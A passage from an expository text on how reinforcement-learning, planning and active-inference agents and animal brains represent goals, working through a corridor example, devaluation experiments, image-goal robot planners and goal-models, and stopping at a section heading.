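Paredes and Ruml's harvester had a scoring rule for deliveries and moves but no explicitly stored goal. Reinforcement learning usually expresses an agent's aim as such a rule. Some agents use the rule every time they choose an action, while others use a learned estimate of it or follow tendencies that it produced during training. These agents can behave identically until someone changes the rule.

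### Reward, value and the goal test

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions, as in classical planning. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward on step t by γᵗ⁻¹, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

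The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. For an agent that always acts as well as possible,

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In other words, a state is worth the expected reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

A goal test is a special case of a reward function. The designer gives a reward of 1 for the step that first makes the goal true and 0 for every other step, and ends the episode there. If the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and actions have certain outcomes, an agent that maximizes discounted reward takes the shortest route to the goal, and a start state n steps away has value γⁿ⁻¹. If γ is 1, a slow route is as good as a fast one, and the value of a state is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the goal from it.

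In the corridor, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, and γ = 0.9. In cell 3 with the key, the agent is one step from the door, so that state is worth 1. The earlier states on the route, going backwards, are worth 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and, at the start, 0.59 (0.9⁵). The agent can use these values to choose between moves, which it couldn't do with the transition table alone. From the start, a step left leads to a state worth 0.66, and a step right leads to one worth only 0.53 because the agent would have to come back for the key.

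Reward functions can also express aims that never end, like the harvester's. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes the reward hypothesis, a common assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a suitable sum of rewards, and cites recent theoretical work that casts doubt on it. One difficulty is that a reward that depends only on the current room cannot express the patrol's goal of visiting every room. A designer can get around this by adding a list of visited rooms to the state, but this moves part of the goal into the description of the world.

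### Where a learning agent keeps its aim

A planner with a known reward function, like the harvester's, is the simplest design. Someone can read the function and replace it, and the planner will use the new function for its next decision.

Many agents have to learn the reward. One example is PlaNet, which *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) includes in its history of the field. PlaNet learns to predict the outcomes of its actions and the reward they will bring, and it searches over action sequences at every decision. The reward predictor is a separate part, so an engineer could replace it, but nobody can read a neural network's weights the way they can read a line of PDDL.

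MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing their rules, also searches with a learned model. One network turns the current position into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and the reward, and a third estimates the value and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three so that the predicted rewards, values and moves are accurate. Training does not require the internal state to keep information about the position that these predictions don't need, so even the transition model is fitted to the reward. If someone changed what counted as winning, the model might lack information that the new goal required.

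A trained policy may contain no representation of reward. The reward function shaped the policy during training, but at run time the policy only turns situations into actions, as the two-rule corridor controller does ("without the key, step left; with the key, step right").

Dreamer, a relative of PlaNet, combines a learned model with such a policy. It trains the policy on futures predicted by the model, then uses the policy to act without searching. Replacing the reward predictor can change PlaNet's next action, but it doesn't affect Dreamer's actions until the policy is retrained. Mylonas and Spyropoulos observe that the reward predictors, value functions and policies in all these systems are tied to the task. A new goal may require new versions of these parts even if the learned dynamics remain usable.

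### Taking away the door's reward

If someone removes the reward after an agent has learned to walk to the door, a planner that uses the reward function computes a value of 0 for every action. It may wander, but it stops heading for the door at once.

An agent with cached values stores a number for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest number. At the start, its stored values are 0.59 for left and 0.48 for right. Removing the reward does not change these numbers, so the agent still sets off to the left. Suppose it learns by moving each stored value halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and 0.9 times the best stored value in the next state. The values for the first five steps do not change, because they already match this sum. The last step no longer brings a reward, so its value falls from 1 to 0.5.

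The start is still worth 0.59, so the agent sets off again. When it reaches cell 3 with the key, the door is worth 0.5 and going back is worth 0.81, because the values further back are still too high. The agent turns back and wanders near the door while the old values fall.

Psychologists use the same test on animals and call it outcome devaluation. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) describes the standard version. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then pair the food with a treatment that causes nausea, and later return the rat to the lever. They usually deliver no food in this last stage, so the rat cannot learn from pressing the lever that the food has lost its value.

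Rats that have learned to press a lever for food can hold back from pressing once that food has made them ill, even if they never became ill after pressing. To do so, they have to combine what they know about the lever producing food with what they know about the food making them ill. Verschure and colleagues accordingly require that, in goal-directed action, an animal knows what its actions cause and selects them using a representation of the outcome it wants. In some experiments, rats trained for much longer keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit. The same action can therefore be either goal-directed or habitual in the same animal.

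The devaluation step is essential because an action that persists without reward isn't necessarily a habit. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* (Stoianov, Pennartz and colleagues, 2018) simulated an experiment in which rats explored a maze of three rooms. Targets in one room gave a reward on 75% of trials, and targets in the others on 25%. In a later test without any rewards, the rats still preferred the richer room. The simulated agent did too, although it was a planner, because nothing had changed its stored estimates of reward.

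That agent has one component that predicts the next location and another that estimates the reward at a location for a given goal. Before choosing, it could also simulate short routes, which Stoianov and colleagues call forward sweeps. In the first phase of training, it succeeded on 69% of trials when it used sweeps for both choosing and learning, 62% when it used them only for choosing, 39% when it used them only for learning, and 36% when it used them for neither. Most of the benefit in this maze came from looking ahead when choosing. The sweeps became shorter as the agent grew more certain. Researchers have recorded a similar decline in rats, whose brain activity at a junction sometimes resembles the activity seen when they run down one branch and then the other.

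### The successor representation

An agent can pass the devaluation test without simulating anything. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent can expect to be in each state if it continues to behave as it does now, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1(sₜ = s′)],

where sₜ is the state after t steps and 1(…) is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. A separate list w gives the reward for entering each state. The value of a state is then

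V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) w(s′).

For an agent that walks from the start to the door, the entry in M for "cell 0, key" is 0.9, because the agent reaches that state on the second step. The entry for the door is 0.59. If the door has a weight of 1 and everything else has 0, the start is worth 0.59. Moving the weight to "cell 0, key" makes the start worth 0.9, and deleting it makes the start worth 0. These edits change one or two weights and leave M unchanged.

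M's weakness is that it combines how the corridor works with how the agent tends to move. Suppose someone leaves a second key in cell 3, so the agent can reach the door in two steps to the right. The table compares how three agents respond, assuming that any reward function or weights they use, and the planner's transition table, have been updated.

| Change in the corridor | Planner | Agent with a successor table | Agent with cached values |
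|---|---|---|---|
| The door loses its reward | stops heading for the door at once | stops heading for the door at once | keeps going until it relearns |
| A second key appears in cell 3 | takes the two-step route at once | fetches the old key until it relearns | fetches the old key until it relearns |

### Does goal-directed mean model-based?

The devaluation experiments suggest that goal-directed behaviour is model-based and habits are model-free. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety forum, considers this idea, drawing on a standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which describes habits as "controlled by antecedent stimuli" and goal-directed behaviour as "controlled by its consequences". The post compares this distinction with two programs that make identical moves at noughts and crosses, one by searching through the possible continuations and the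 other by looking up the position in a giant table. Most people would call only the first goal-directed.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter objects that some powerful model-free systems also seem goal-directed, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played complex video games, and AlphaZero without its search. Another example is an agent that has no model of the maze it is in but reliably gets out of simple mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. The commenter thinks of goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

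The two sides use different tests. If "goal-directed" means that an agent reliably reaches some end, then OpenAI Five qualifies. Under the devaluation test, an agent's choice must depend on the outcome's current value. A fixed policy trained to win would fail this test because it would keep trying to win after winning had lost its value.

Even by the stricter test, being model-based is not equivalent to being goal-directed. The successor agent responds to devaluation, although it has no model that predicts the next state from an action. Dreamer has such a model but would not respond until it had retrained its policy. To pass, an agent needs some link from its actions to their outcomes, such as a transition model, and it has to use the current worth of those outcomes when it chooses.

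Verschure and colleagues also object that even "model-free" learning relies on a model to divide experience into states. Richens and colleagues' theorem also makes the distinction between model-free and model-based agents less clear, although it does not cover an agent with only one goal, such as winning a particular game.

### Goals as inputs

Designers can make the goal an input instead of building a single reward into the agent. A universal value function V(s, g) estimates how much reward the agent would get from state s if the reward were for reaching g. In the corridor, the start has a value of 0.9 for the goal "hold the key" and 0.59 for "stand at the door". A goal-conditioned policy, like the one in Zhu's notation, also takes g as an input. Changing g can change the next action without any search or relearning, but the policy may do badly on goals unlike those it was trained on.

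Such an agent is hard to train if it rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent early in training tries to reach the door but wanders and ends up in cell 0 with the key. It receives no reward for this attempt. Hindsight relabelling stores the same steps with a different goal, "hold the key", which makes them an example of success. The new label is valid because, as Zhu assumed, a step has the same effect in the corridor whatever the agent's goal.

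*V-JEPA 2* (2025) used relabelling to train a rival system, Octo, for comparison. The training program took random segments of recorded robot movements and used an image from up to 20 time steps later as the goal. Octo learned to imitate the movements that led to that image.

The paper's own robot system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans instead of imitating. Its developers trained an encoder on internet video to turn an image into an embedding, a grid of number lists. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to estimate how each movement would change the embedding. The predictor received no rewards, task descriptions or information about which attempts had succeeded, so this world model did not include a goal.

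A person supplies the goal as a photograph of the finished scene. At each step the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimize

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

Here z and z_g are the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, s is the position of the robot's hand, and P is the embedding predicted after T steps. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal image, samples again around them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

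On robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, the system always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, while Octo grasped the cup in 15% and never grasped the box. The system also picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

For picking and placing, however, people gave the robot two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. The robot pursued the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching on this schedule whether or not it had grasped the object. The goal is explicit in that anyone can look at the photograph or replace it, but the program did not test whether it had reached a subgoal.

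*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the current successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, does not use intermediate photographs. It trains predictors on data from 12 kinds of robot, using a fixed encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026). Given one photograph of the final scene, its largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded at grasping in 67% of trials, lifting in 50%, and picking and placing in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at picking and placing much more often, but people had divided the task into stages for it.

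Zholus and colleagues also tested π₀.₅, a robot policy that takes its goal as text. It did better at picking and placing (53%) but grasped in only 5% of trials and never lifted the object. Zholus and colleagues suspect that words like "lift" were rare in its training data. A photograph does not depend on vocabulary, but π₀.₅ and the system that takes photographs as goals were trained differently, so the comparison can't show which kind of goal is better.

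A goal image also specifies more than most people want. The STRIPS goal "some box is at b" constrains nothing else, whereas a goal image includes the position of the robot's arm and everything else in view. In one simulated task, the robot had to push an object and return its arm to where it started, so at the start only the object's position differed from the goal image. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded at this task.

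### When the distance misleads the planner

If an agent's target state is given as a photograph, its goal depends on both the photograph and the measure of distance from it, because the agent pursues whatever is close by that measure.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos show that a planner can get stuck when it measures progress by similarity to a goal image. In DotWall, a simulated task, a ball must pass through a doorway to reach a target in another room. A picture of the ball just across the wall from the target looks very similar to the goal image, so the planner sends the ball to the wall. It leaves the ball there because moving it to the doorway would first make the picture look less like the goal.

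In one experiment, the encoder, world model and planner stayed fixed while a small network was trained to change only how the planner compared predictions with the goal. The system first practised from positions near the target, where the original measure worked well, then from positions gradually further away. From successful attempts, the network learned to rate later images as closer to the goal than earlier ones. In 50 matched trials, success rose from 54% to 98%. In the 23 trials where a wall blocked the direct path, the number of successes rose from 4 to 22. The world model was already good enough, and most of the failures came from the original goal measure.

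*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the embedding so that the distance to a goal matches the cost of getting there, which makes the distance a kind of goal-conditioned value function. An ordinary distance cannot match that cost everywhere, because it is the same in both directions and the cost may not be. In the corridor, it takes six steps to get from "cell 3, no key" to "cell 3, key", but the agent can never go back because it cannot put the key down.

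*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) shows that information can be present in an embedding but have little effect on planning. This problem also affects anyone who tries to read a goal from an embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the lighting, which varies by 10, and one for the angle of a block, which varies by 0.1. A person can read the angle from it perfectly. But the planner minimizes squared distance, to which the lighting contributes at most 100 and the angle at most 0.01, so it will match the lighting and practically ignore the block.

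Hu and colleagues prove that even when facts about the task can be decoded perfectly from an embedding, this guarantees almost nothing about distances in the embedding. They also found this mismatch in LeWorldModel, a system that learns its own embedding. In a task with a cube, the rank correlation between distances in the embedding and real differences in the task was 0.00, although simple decoders could recover most of the relevant facts. Training the distances to match the real differences improved success in all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of the planners. Training the system only to make the facts easier to decode helped less consistently. So decoding the block's angle from a goal embedding does not establish that the agent is trying to match that angle.

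Another remedy is to represent a scene as objects. In robot-arm tasks with image goals, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 35.2% success for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1 and 58.3% for the same planner with a better predictor. The full system, which also replaces image patches with object representations, reached 86.1%.

### Goals that shape the state

So far the goal has been separate from the description of the world, at least in principle, but Amir and colleagues argue that in people and animals the goal determines that description. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and its signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent the types of vehicle and whether they are free.

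The theory of telic states starts from experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if the goal ranks them equally. In one example, six routes lead from home to a park. If a person only wants to reach the park, all six form a single telic state. If the person also wants coffee, the routes split into two telic states, depending on whether they pass the café. Learning means changing behaviour until the experiences it produces resemble those in a desirable telic state.

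In the corridor example, all five states in which the agent has the key are equivalent for the goal "hold the key". Merging them shrinks the table from eight states to four, which saves memory but makes retargeting harder. An agent that kept only the four states could not take on the goal "stand at the door", because it would have no record of its position after getting the key.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) review experiments in which brain activity depended on the current goal. When monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots, activity in their prefrontal cortex depended on which task they were doing. When people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, their brain activity reflected how useful each object was for that purpose. Goals also affect what counts as a reward. For example, a runner's satisfaction after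 a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for.

These findings show that goals influence what the brain represents at a given moment, but they don't rule out a more neutral underlying store of knowledge. In Stoianov and colleagues' simulation, the transition model changed only slightly when the reward probabilities changed, which matched recordings from the rats' hippocampus. Amir and colleagues cite other studies in which hippocampal maps do shift with the goal, so the evidence is mixed.

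Their mathematics also keeps part of the division. To simplify the problem, they assume the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. The goal determines how the agent groups the resulting experiences but does not change those probabilities. The theory therefore challenges the idea of a neutral list of states more than that of a neutral transition model.

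Amir and colleagues make a falsifiable prediction about a task in which a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, with time limits between visits. An ordinary state description would have to record every visit and interval, and it would grow exponentially with the number of places. They predict that an agent that uses its goal to determine what to remember should learn the task faster, but they do not report a test.

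### How a concept comes to work as a goal

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gives a different account of how goals and world models become connected. In his account, all human motivation begins with fairly simple, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits can respond to sugar on the tongue but have no concept of a particular cake.

Byrnes's example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When a person first tastes it, the innate circuits produce a reward. The person's world model, which develops by learning to predict experience, already contains a concept of this cake or soon forms one. Learning then assigns a positive value to the concepts that were active when the reward came. Later, the thought "I could order prinsesstårta" activates the same concept, so it gets a high value and is selected over thoughts with lower values. The person carries out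 the plan, although the innate circuits have no representation of menus or waiters.

The goal here consists of a concept in the world model and a learned value attached to it. Both are needed, since the concept alone is only knowledge about cake. The account also predicts devaluation. If the cake makes the person ill, the value attached to the concept falls, and plans that lead to cake become less attractive, including ones the person has never tried.

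*social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the example. It doubts that the brain is planning with its world model here and attributes the order to an association, learned from other people, between thinking about food and ordering it. Both accounts explain an ordinary visit to a café, but they differ on what happens when the usual routine doesn't work, for instance if the café sells the cake only to people who bring their own box. A person with only the association would have no tendency to go and find a box, whereas Byrnes's planner would value finding one because it leads to the cake.

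## Planning by assuming that the goal is reached

A planner can also treat success as already observed and infer which actions would best explain it. Researchers call this planning as inference. A doctor reasons in the same direction, from a symptom back to a disease. The method uses the same transition model as an ordinary search, but it treats the goal as evidence.

### Success as evidence

The calculation is Bayes' rule:

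p(actions | success) ∝ p(success | actions) p(actions).

The last term, the prior, is the probability of each action sequence before the agent considers its goal. The transition model and the goal test together determine p(success | actions). The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes this inference as fixing both ends of a chain, the start state and the goal at the last step, and inferring what lies between them.

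For the goal "stand at the door", p(success | actions) is 1 for only one of the corridor's 64 six-step sequences, so that sequence gets all the probability, as in the earlier example. For the goal "hold the key", 31 sequences succeed, and each gets a probability of 1/31 if all 64 start out equally likely. Of these 31, 22 begin with a step left, so the probability that the first step is left is 71%. The other nine waste at least one step but still fetch the key in time. Inference favours the quickest route only if the designer makes speed part of success, for instance by allowing just two steps.

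If some outcomes are better than others, the designer can make success a yes-or-no event that is more probable after a better outcome. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, explain why this works better than assuming a desired outcome directly. Suppose the corridor agent has only four steps and gives the door a weight of 0.9 and the key a weight of 0.1. If it picks a goal at random using these weights and then plans for it, it will pick the door nine times out of ten, although the door is six steps away. If it assumes success instead, the door gets no probability because no four-step sequence leads there, and the six sequences that fetch the key share all of it.

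### A rat with two levers

*Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) proposes that the brain plans this way. In its simplest simulation, a rat can press a left lever for a food it likes or a right lever for one it likes less. The model converts these rewards into success probabilities of 1.00 and 0.75, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that the rat will press each lever. It then assumes success and multiplies each lever's starting probability by its success probability, which gives 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.5 for the left and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for the right. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.57 and 0.43. The model uses these results as its new prior and assumes success again. With each repetition, the left lever's probability rises, first to 0.64, then to 0.70, and eventually approaches 1.

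The repetition is needed because a single pass can give the wrong answer. If the rat began with a habit that gave the right lever a probability of 0.9, one pass would reduce this only to 0.87, and the left lever would not become more probable than the right until the eighth pass.

Plans with several steps cause another problem. Imagine a maze in which a left turn leads to a choice between cheese (worth 4) and nothing, and a right turn leads to a choice between carrots (3) and water (2). While the second turn is undecided, going left is worth 2 on average and going right is worth 2.5, so the model at first favors going right. As it settles on the cheese for the second turn, it comes to favor going left. Solway and Botvinick prove that the repeated procedure finds the best plan. They also predict that people who have to answer quickly in such a maze will do worse than chance.

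Solway and Botvinick simulated published experiments, mostly with reward values they had chosen themselves, and compared the pattern of results instead of fitting the model to data. The model passed the devaluation test. In another experiment, rats could press a lever that delivered a preferred food 5% of the time. When the experimenters began to deliver that food equally often whatever the rats did, the rats switched to a chain that delivered a different food, and so did the model. These results show that inference can produce goal-directed behaviour, but other planning methods can produce much of it too. Solway and Botvinick concede that one standard method, value iteration, might show the same change of direction in the maze.

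### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes both perception and action as inference. The agent has no separate reward function. Its goal is a probability distribution over observations, in which the observations it wants have a high probability. The agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. In the form given by *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), the score is

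G(π) = −E[ln p_C(o)] − E[D_KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))].

Here o stands for future observations, s for future states, p_C for the preferred distribution and q for the agent's own predictions. E is the average over the observations the agent predicts, and D_KL measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first term, which is goal-seeking, is small when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. The second, which is information-seeking, lowers the plan's score by the amount the agent expects to learn about the state of the world. *Planning and navigation as active inference* (Kaplan and Friston, 2018) adds a similar term for learning how states produce observations.

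Suppose the corridor agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to ending at the door and 0.1 to ending elsewhere. A notice on the wall carries one of two equally likely messages, neither about the door, and stopping to read it would make the agent miss the door. Going to the door scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Reading the notice scores −ln 0.1 − ln 2 = 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61, where ln 2 is the information gained. The agent chooses the lower score and goes to the door. If the preferences were 0.6 and 0.4, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.22, and the agent would read the notice.

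As the agent's preference for the door approaches certainty, the goal-seeking term penalizes any risk of missing it increasingly heavily, and information matters mainly when it helps the agent get there. The information-seeking term measures only what the agent learns about the world, so it doesn't assess whether the door is the right goal. This term is zero for every plan when there is nothing left to learn, and the agent then pursues only its preference. If every plan is certain to reach the door, the goal-seeking term is the same for all of them and the agent chooses the one from which it will learn most.

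Friston's followers often present this balance as a consequence of a single principle, that agents minimize surprise. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) shows that the information-seeking term comes from the way the theory defines expected free energy, and doesn't follow from extending the usual free energy into the future. The term may still be useful, but a designer has to choose to include it.

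If the corridor agent can look only three steps ahead and the door is farther away, none of its plans reach the door, so the goal-seeking term cannot distinguish between them. Kaplan and Friston address this problem in a simulated maze by giving the agent preferences that depend on its situation and act as subgoals. *From pixels to planning* works backwards from the goal to find which states still have a path to it.

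Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much subgoals matter. Their agents had to cross a grid of three by three squares without knowing at first what their moves did. Some agents had subgoals, in the form of a strong preference for a particular square at every time step, while others had a preference only for the final square. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts each. The agents with subgoals all succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Among the others, success dipped at around the 50th attempt, and afterwards at least 60% succeeded on most attempts. But the agents with subgoals kept to one route and learned less about the grid, while the others eventually discovered all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge would help if a route were blocked, but they did not test this.

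### A prediction that the agent does not revise

In active inference, a preference has the same mathematical form as a prediction, but the agent keeps it even when the preferred observation fails to appear. The agent then changes its actions instead of revising the preference as it would an ordinary prediction.

No observation counts against the preference, so it is not a goal hypothesis. Torresan and colleagues point out that designers generally have to specify the preference in advance, since these agents usually cannot learn what they should do. An agent that had to guess what counts as success would also need beliefs about its goal that evidence could change.

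Some philosophers worry that a purely predictive theory of the mind cannot include desires. *Active Inference* (2026) cites the reply that active inference includes them as preferences. *Hierarchical Active Inference* instead says that the theory absorbs the value of an outcome into prior beliefs and so needs no separate representation of value. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, but an engineer can tell preferences from beliefs in the program. In the usual version for discrete states, the preferences are in one array and the transition probabilities in another. The engineer can read and replace the first array without changing the second, so the goal is explicit.

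Reading an agent's preferences is still not enough to predict its behaviour. Gottwald and Braun show that researchers have combined preferences with the world model in several ways, and that the resulting agents behave differently even in simple grids. They also ask whether an agent should match its preferred distribution or just make preferred outcomes likely. If the preferences are 0.9 for reaching the door and 0.1 for failing, a plan that always reaches the door scores 0.11 in the formula above, where lower is better. A plan that fails one time in ten scores 0 because its outcomes match the preferences exactly. An engineer who wrote 0.9 to mean "I want this very much" would get an agent that prefers the less reliable plan.

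### Wishful thinking

If an agent represents its preferences and its beliefs in the same way, it may confuse them. Suppose the corridor agent has lost track of its position and considers it equally likely to be at the door or just in front of it. A sensor that is right 80% of the time reports that the agent is not at the door. The agent should now assign a probability of 0.2 to being there. If it mistakenly uses its preference of 0.9 as its prior belief, it compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and gets a probability of 0.69, so it concludes that it has probably reached the door and stops.

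*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines a wishful thinker as someone who systematically believes what they strongly desire unless they have a reason to believe the contrary. Its logic rules out wishful thinking in ideal agents by using two independent rankings of possible worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability.

Wishful thinking can be hard to detect from an agent's behavior. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) proves that, in its model, a wishful agent with payoffs u behaves exactly like an unbiased one with payoffs exp(ρu), where ρ measures how wishful the first agent is. For example, if ρ is 1, the agent prefers an even chance of 1.9 or nothing to a certain payoff of 1. To tell whether this agent is too optimistic or just likes risk, an observer would have to examine its beliefs separately from its preferences.

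Solway and Botvinick's model has a mild form of the problem. Pressing one lever gives the simulated rat its preferred food 5% of the time, but assuming success raises the model's estimate to 8%. The model still chooses correctly because it compares plans using the original 5%. Solway and Botvinick connect the raised estimate with an experiment in which people were more confident of winning a draw if they had picked their own ticket. The neural network version of their model includes both estimates that assume success and estimates that don't.

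Active inference models can avoid the error in a similar way. Torresan and colleagues' agents use their preferences only to compare plans, not to infer where they are or where each plan would take them. This keeps the preferences from distorting an agent's belief about its position, but it doesn't protect the agent from misleading observations. For example, an agent that prefers to *see* the door could satisfy that preference with a picture of the door in front of its camera.

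*separating prediction from goal seeking* (2026), a forum post, recommends the same separation to people. It argues that people who refuse to imagine bad futures are unprepared when they happen, though its evidence is mostly personal observation. Complete separation is difficult for any agent that plans several steps ahead, because it has to predict its own later choices. In the maze with the cheese, the value of the first turn depends on what the rat expects to do at the second, which it has not yet decided.

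### Goals and planned steps in the brain

Several studies have looked for goals and planned steps in the brain. In an experiment by Mushiake and colleagues, which Solway and Botvinick describe, monkeys steered a cursor through a maze to a goal. Before the first movement, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were active for a particular move in the sequence, such as "left" at the second step. Neurons for all three steps became active at about the same time. A related study found that prefrontal neurons represented the final goal and the next location in parallel.

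*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern with active inference. In its model of the maze task, the goal is a preference for one of 25 locations. Fifteen groups of simulated neurons represent the plan, one for each of five actions at each of three steps. When the goal appears, the groups exchange signals until they settle on the most likely plan. In one maze, the groups for "up" first, "left" second and "left" third remain active together. The groups for all three steps have to be active at once because a later step can change which first step is best.

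Donnarumma and colleagues compared the model with three published monkey studies. In two of them, the monkeys memorized a series of targets and then looked at them in order or, in some trials, in reverse. The model reproduced the main patterns, including nearly independent patterns of activity for the first, second and third targets. But the designers had given the model a separate group of neurons for each step, so finding separate steps in its activity doesn't test the theory. They had also chosen some of the model neurons' response properties to match the recordings. The order in which the steps settled, however, emerged from the inference. The comparisons mainly concern planned steps, so they provide little evidence about how the brain stores the goal itself.

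Zarr and Brown (2023), in *Foundations of human spatial problem solving*, looked for the goal more directly, using a model called GOLSA (Goal-Oriented Learning and Selection of Action). One layer of the model represents the goal. Activity spreads backwards from it through a second layer, so that states closer to the goal become more active. A third layer marks the states the agent can reach in one step, and a fourth selects the most active of these as the next state to aim for. At the start of the corridor, the fourth layer would select cell 1, five steps from the door, over cell 3, seven steps away.

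People in a brain scanner played a game with four locations, in which they had to fetch a key and then open a chest. They learned which buttons to press only after they had time to plan, so that the scans would show planning and not finger movements. For each pair of 96 conditions, Zarr and Brown measured how similar the activity was in each layer of the model and in each small region of the brain. A layer and a region matched if the same pairs were similar in both. The goal layer and the layer around it matched the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the layer for the next state matched partly overlapping regions.

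The matches were statistically significant, but the highest correlations were all below 0.09. The regions for the goal and for closeness to the goal overlapped considerably, so the scans do not show a separate store for the goal. The goal layer also matched visual areas, perhaps because the players had seen the key and chest on a screen. Zarr and Brown call their account tentative and leave comparisons with other models to future work.

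Solway and Botvinick use recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex to argue against Friston's early version of active inference, which had no explicit representation of reward. When monkeys chose between two juices, some neurons there responded to the value of one juice on offer, regardless of which juice the monkey chose. This is good evidence that the brain represents the value of an outcome separately from the chosen action. It doesn't establish whether the brain uses that value as a reward or as a preference in an inference, since either kind of model could include such neurons.

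### Goal-models

Drawing on this tradition, Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) proposes describing what an intelligent agent wants with a goal-model, which is like a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Economists usually use a utility function instead, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world.

In Ngo's view, utility functions are "global but shallow" and goal-models are "local but deep". A utility function can rank any two states, but usually by simple features such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse one imperfect cathedral is than another. A goal-model also lets the agent compare the current world with the desired one and move towards it, just as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating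 how bad each possible miss would be.

Ngo accepts that planning this way works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company has to choose between plans before steering towards that goal. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting an identity, such as "I'm a successful person", so a kind of steering guides the choice too. When a commenter asks where identities come from, Ngo replies that people adopt those that fit their earlier identities, and that the process ultimately goes back to what the brain has rewarded. If so, a goal-model may describe how an adult pursues a goal, but reward is still needed to explain how the person came to have it.

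Another commenter gives the decision transformer as a working example. This network is trained to predict recorded behaviour, such as people playing Atari games. To use it as an agent, someone specifies that the player wins, and the network predicts the player's next action. It has no utility function and often plays reasonably well. But it can choose actions that merely accompany winning rather than cause it. It also doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win, because its choice depends on how it predicts the player will act later. In the maze with the cheese, if the recorded rats turned at random at the second junction, turning right first would look better.

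A supporter of goal-models argues that they would help an agent whose goal depends on something that turns out not to exist. Unlike a list of scores, a detailed model records why each part of the goal matters, so the agent can use those reasons to rebuild the goal.

The strongest reason to keep utility functions is uncertainty. Ngo says that asking whether an architect would prefer one chance of one cathedral to a different chance of another "feels like the wrong question". But a planner often faces such choices, for instance when a bold design might collapse and a plain one would not. A picture of the ideal cathedral does not specify how much risk is worth taking, and the proposal, which Ngo calls "fairly inchoate", does not yet include a rule for choosing between gambles. Active inference can compare such gambles because it expresses preferences as probabilities. The term −ln p_C(o) assigns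 a number to every possible observation, so it is a utility function with the sign reversed.

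## Agents that must work out what counts as success

Most of the agents described so far received their goal as a condition, a reward, a photograph or a preference. An agent that receives no goal has to guess what counts as success and then test that guess, so its goal is a goal hypothesis. Inferring what another person wants is a related problem, but here the only evidence is whether the environment signals success.

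### Games without instructions

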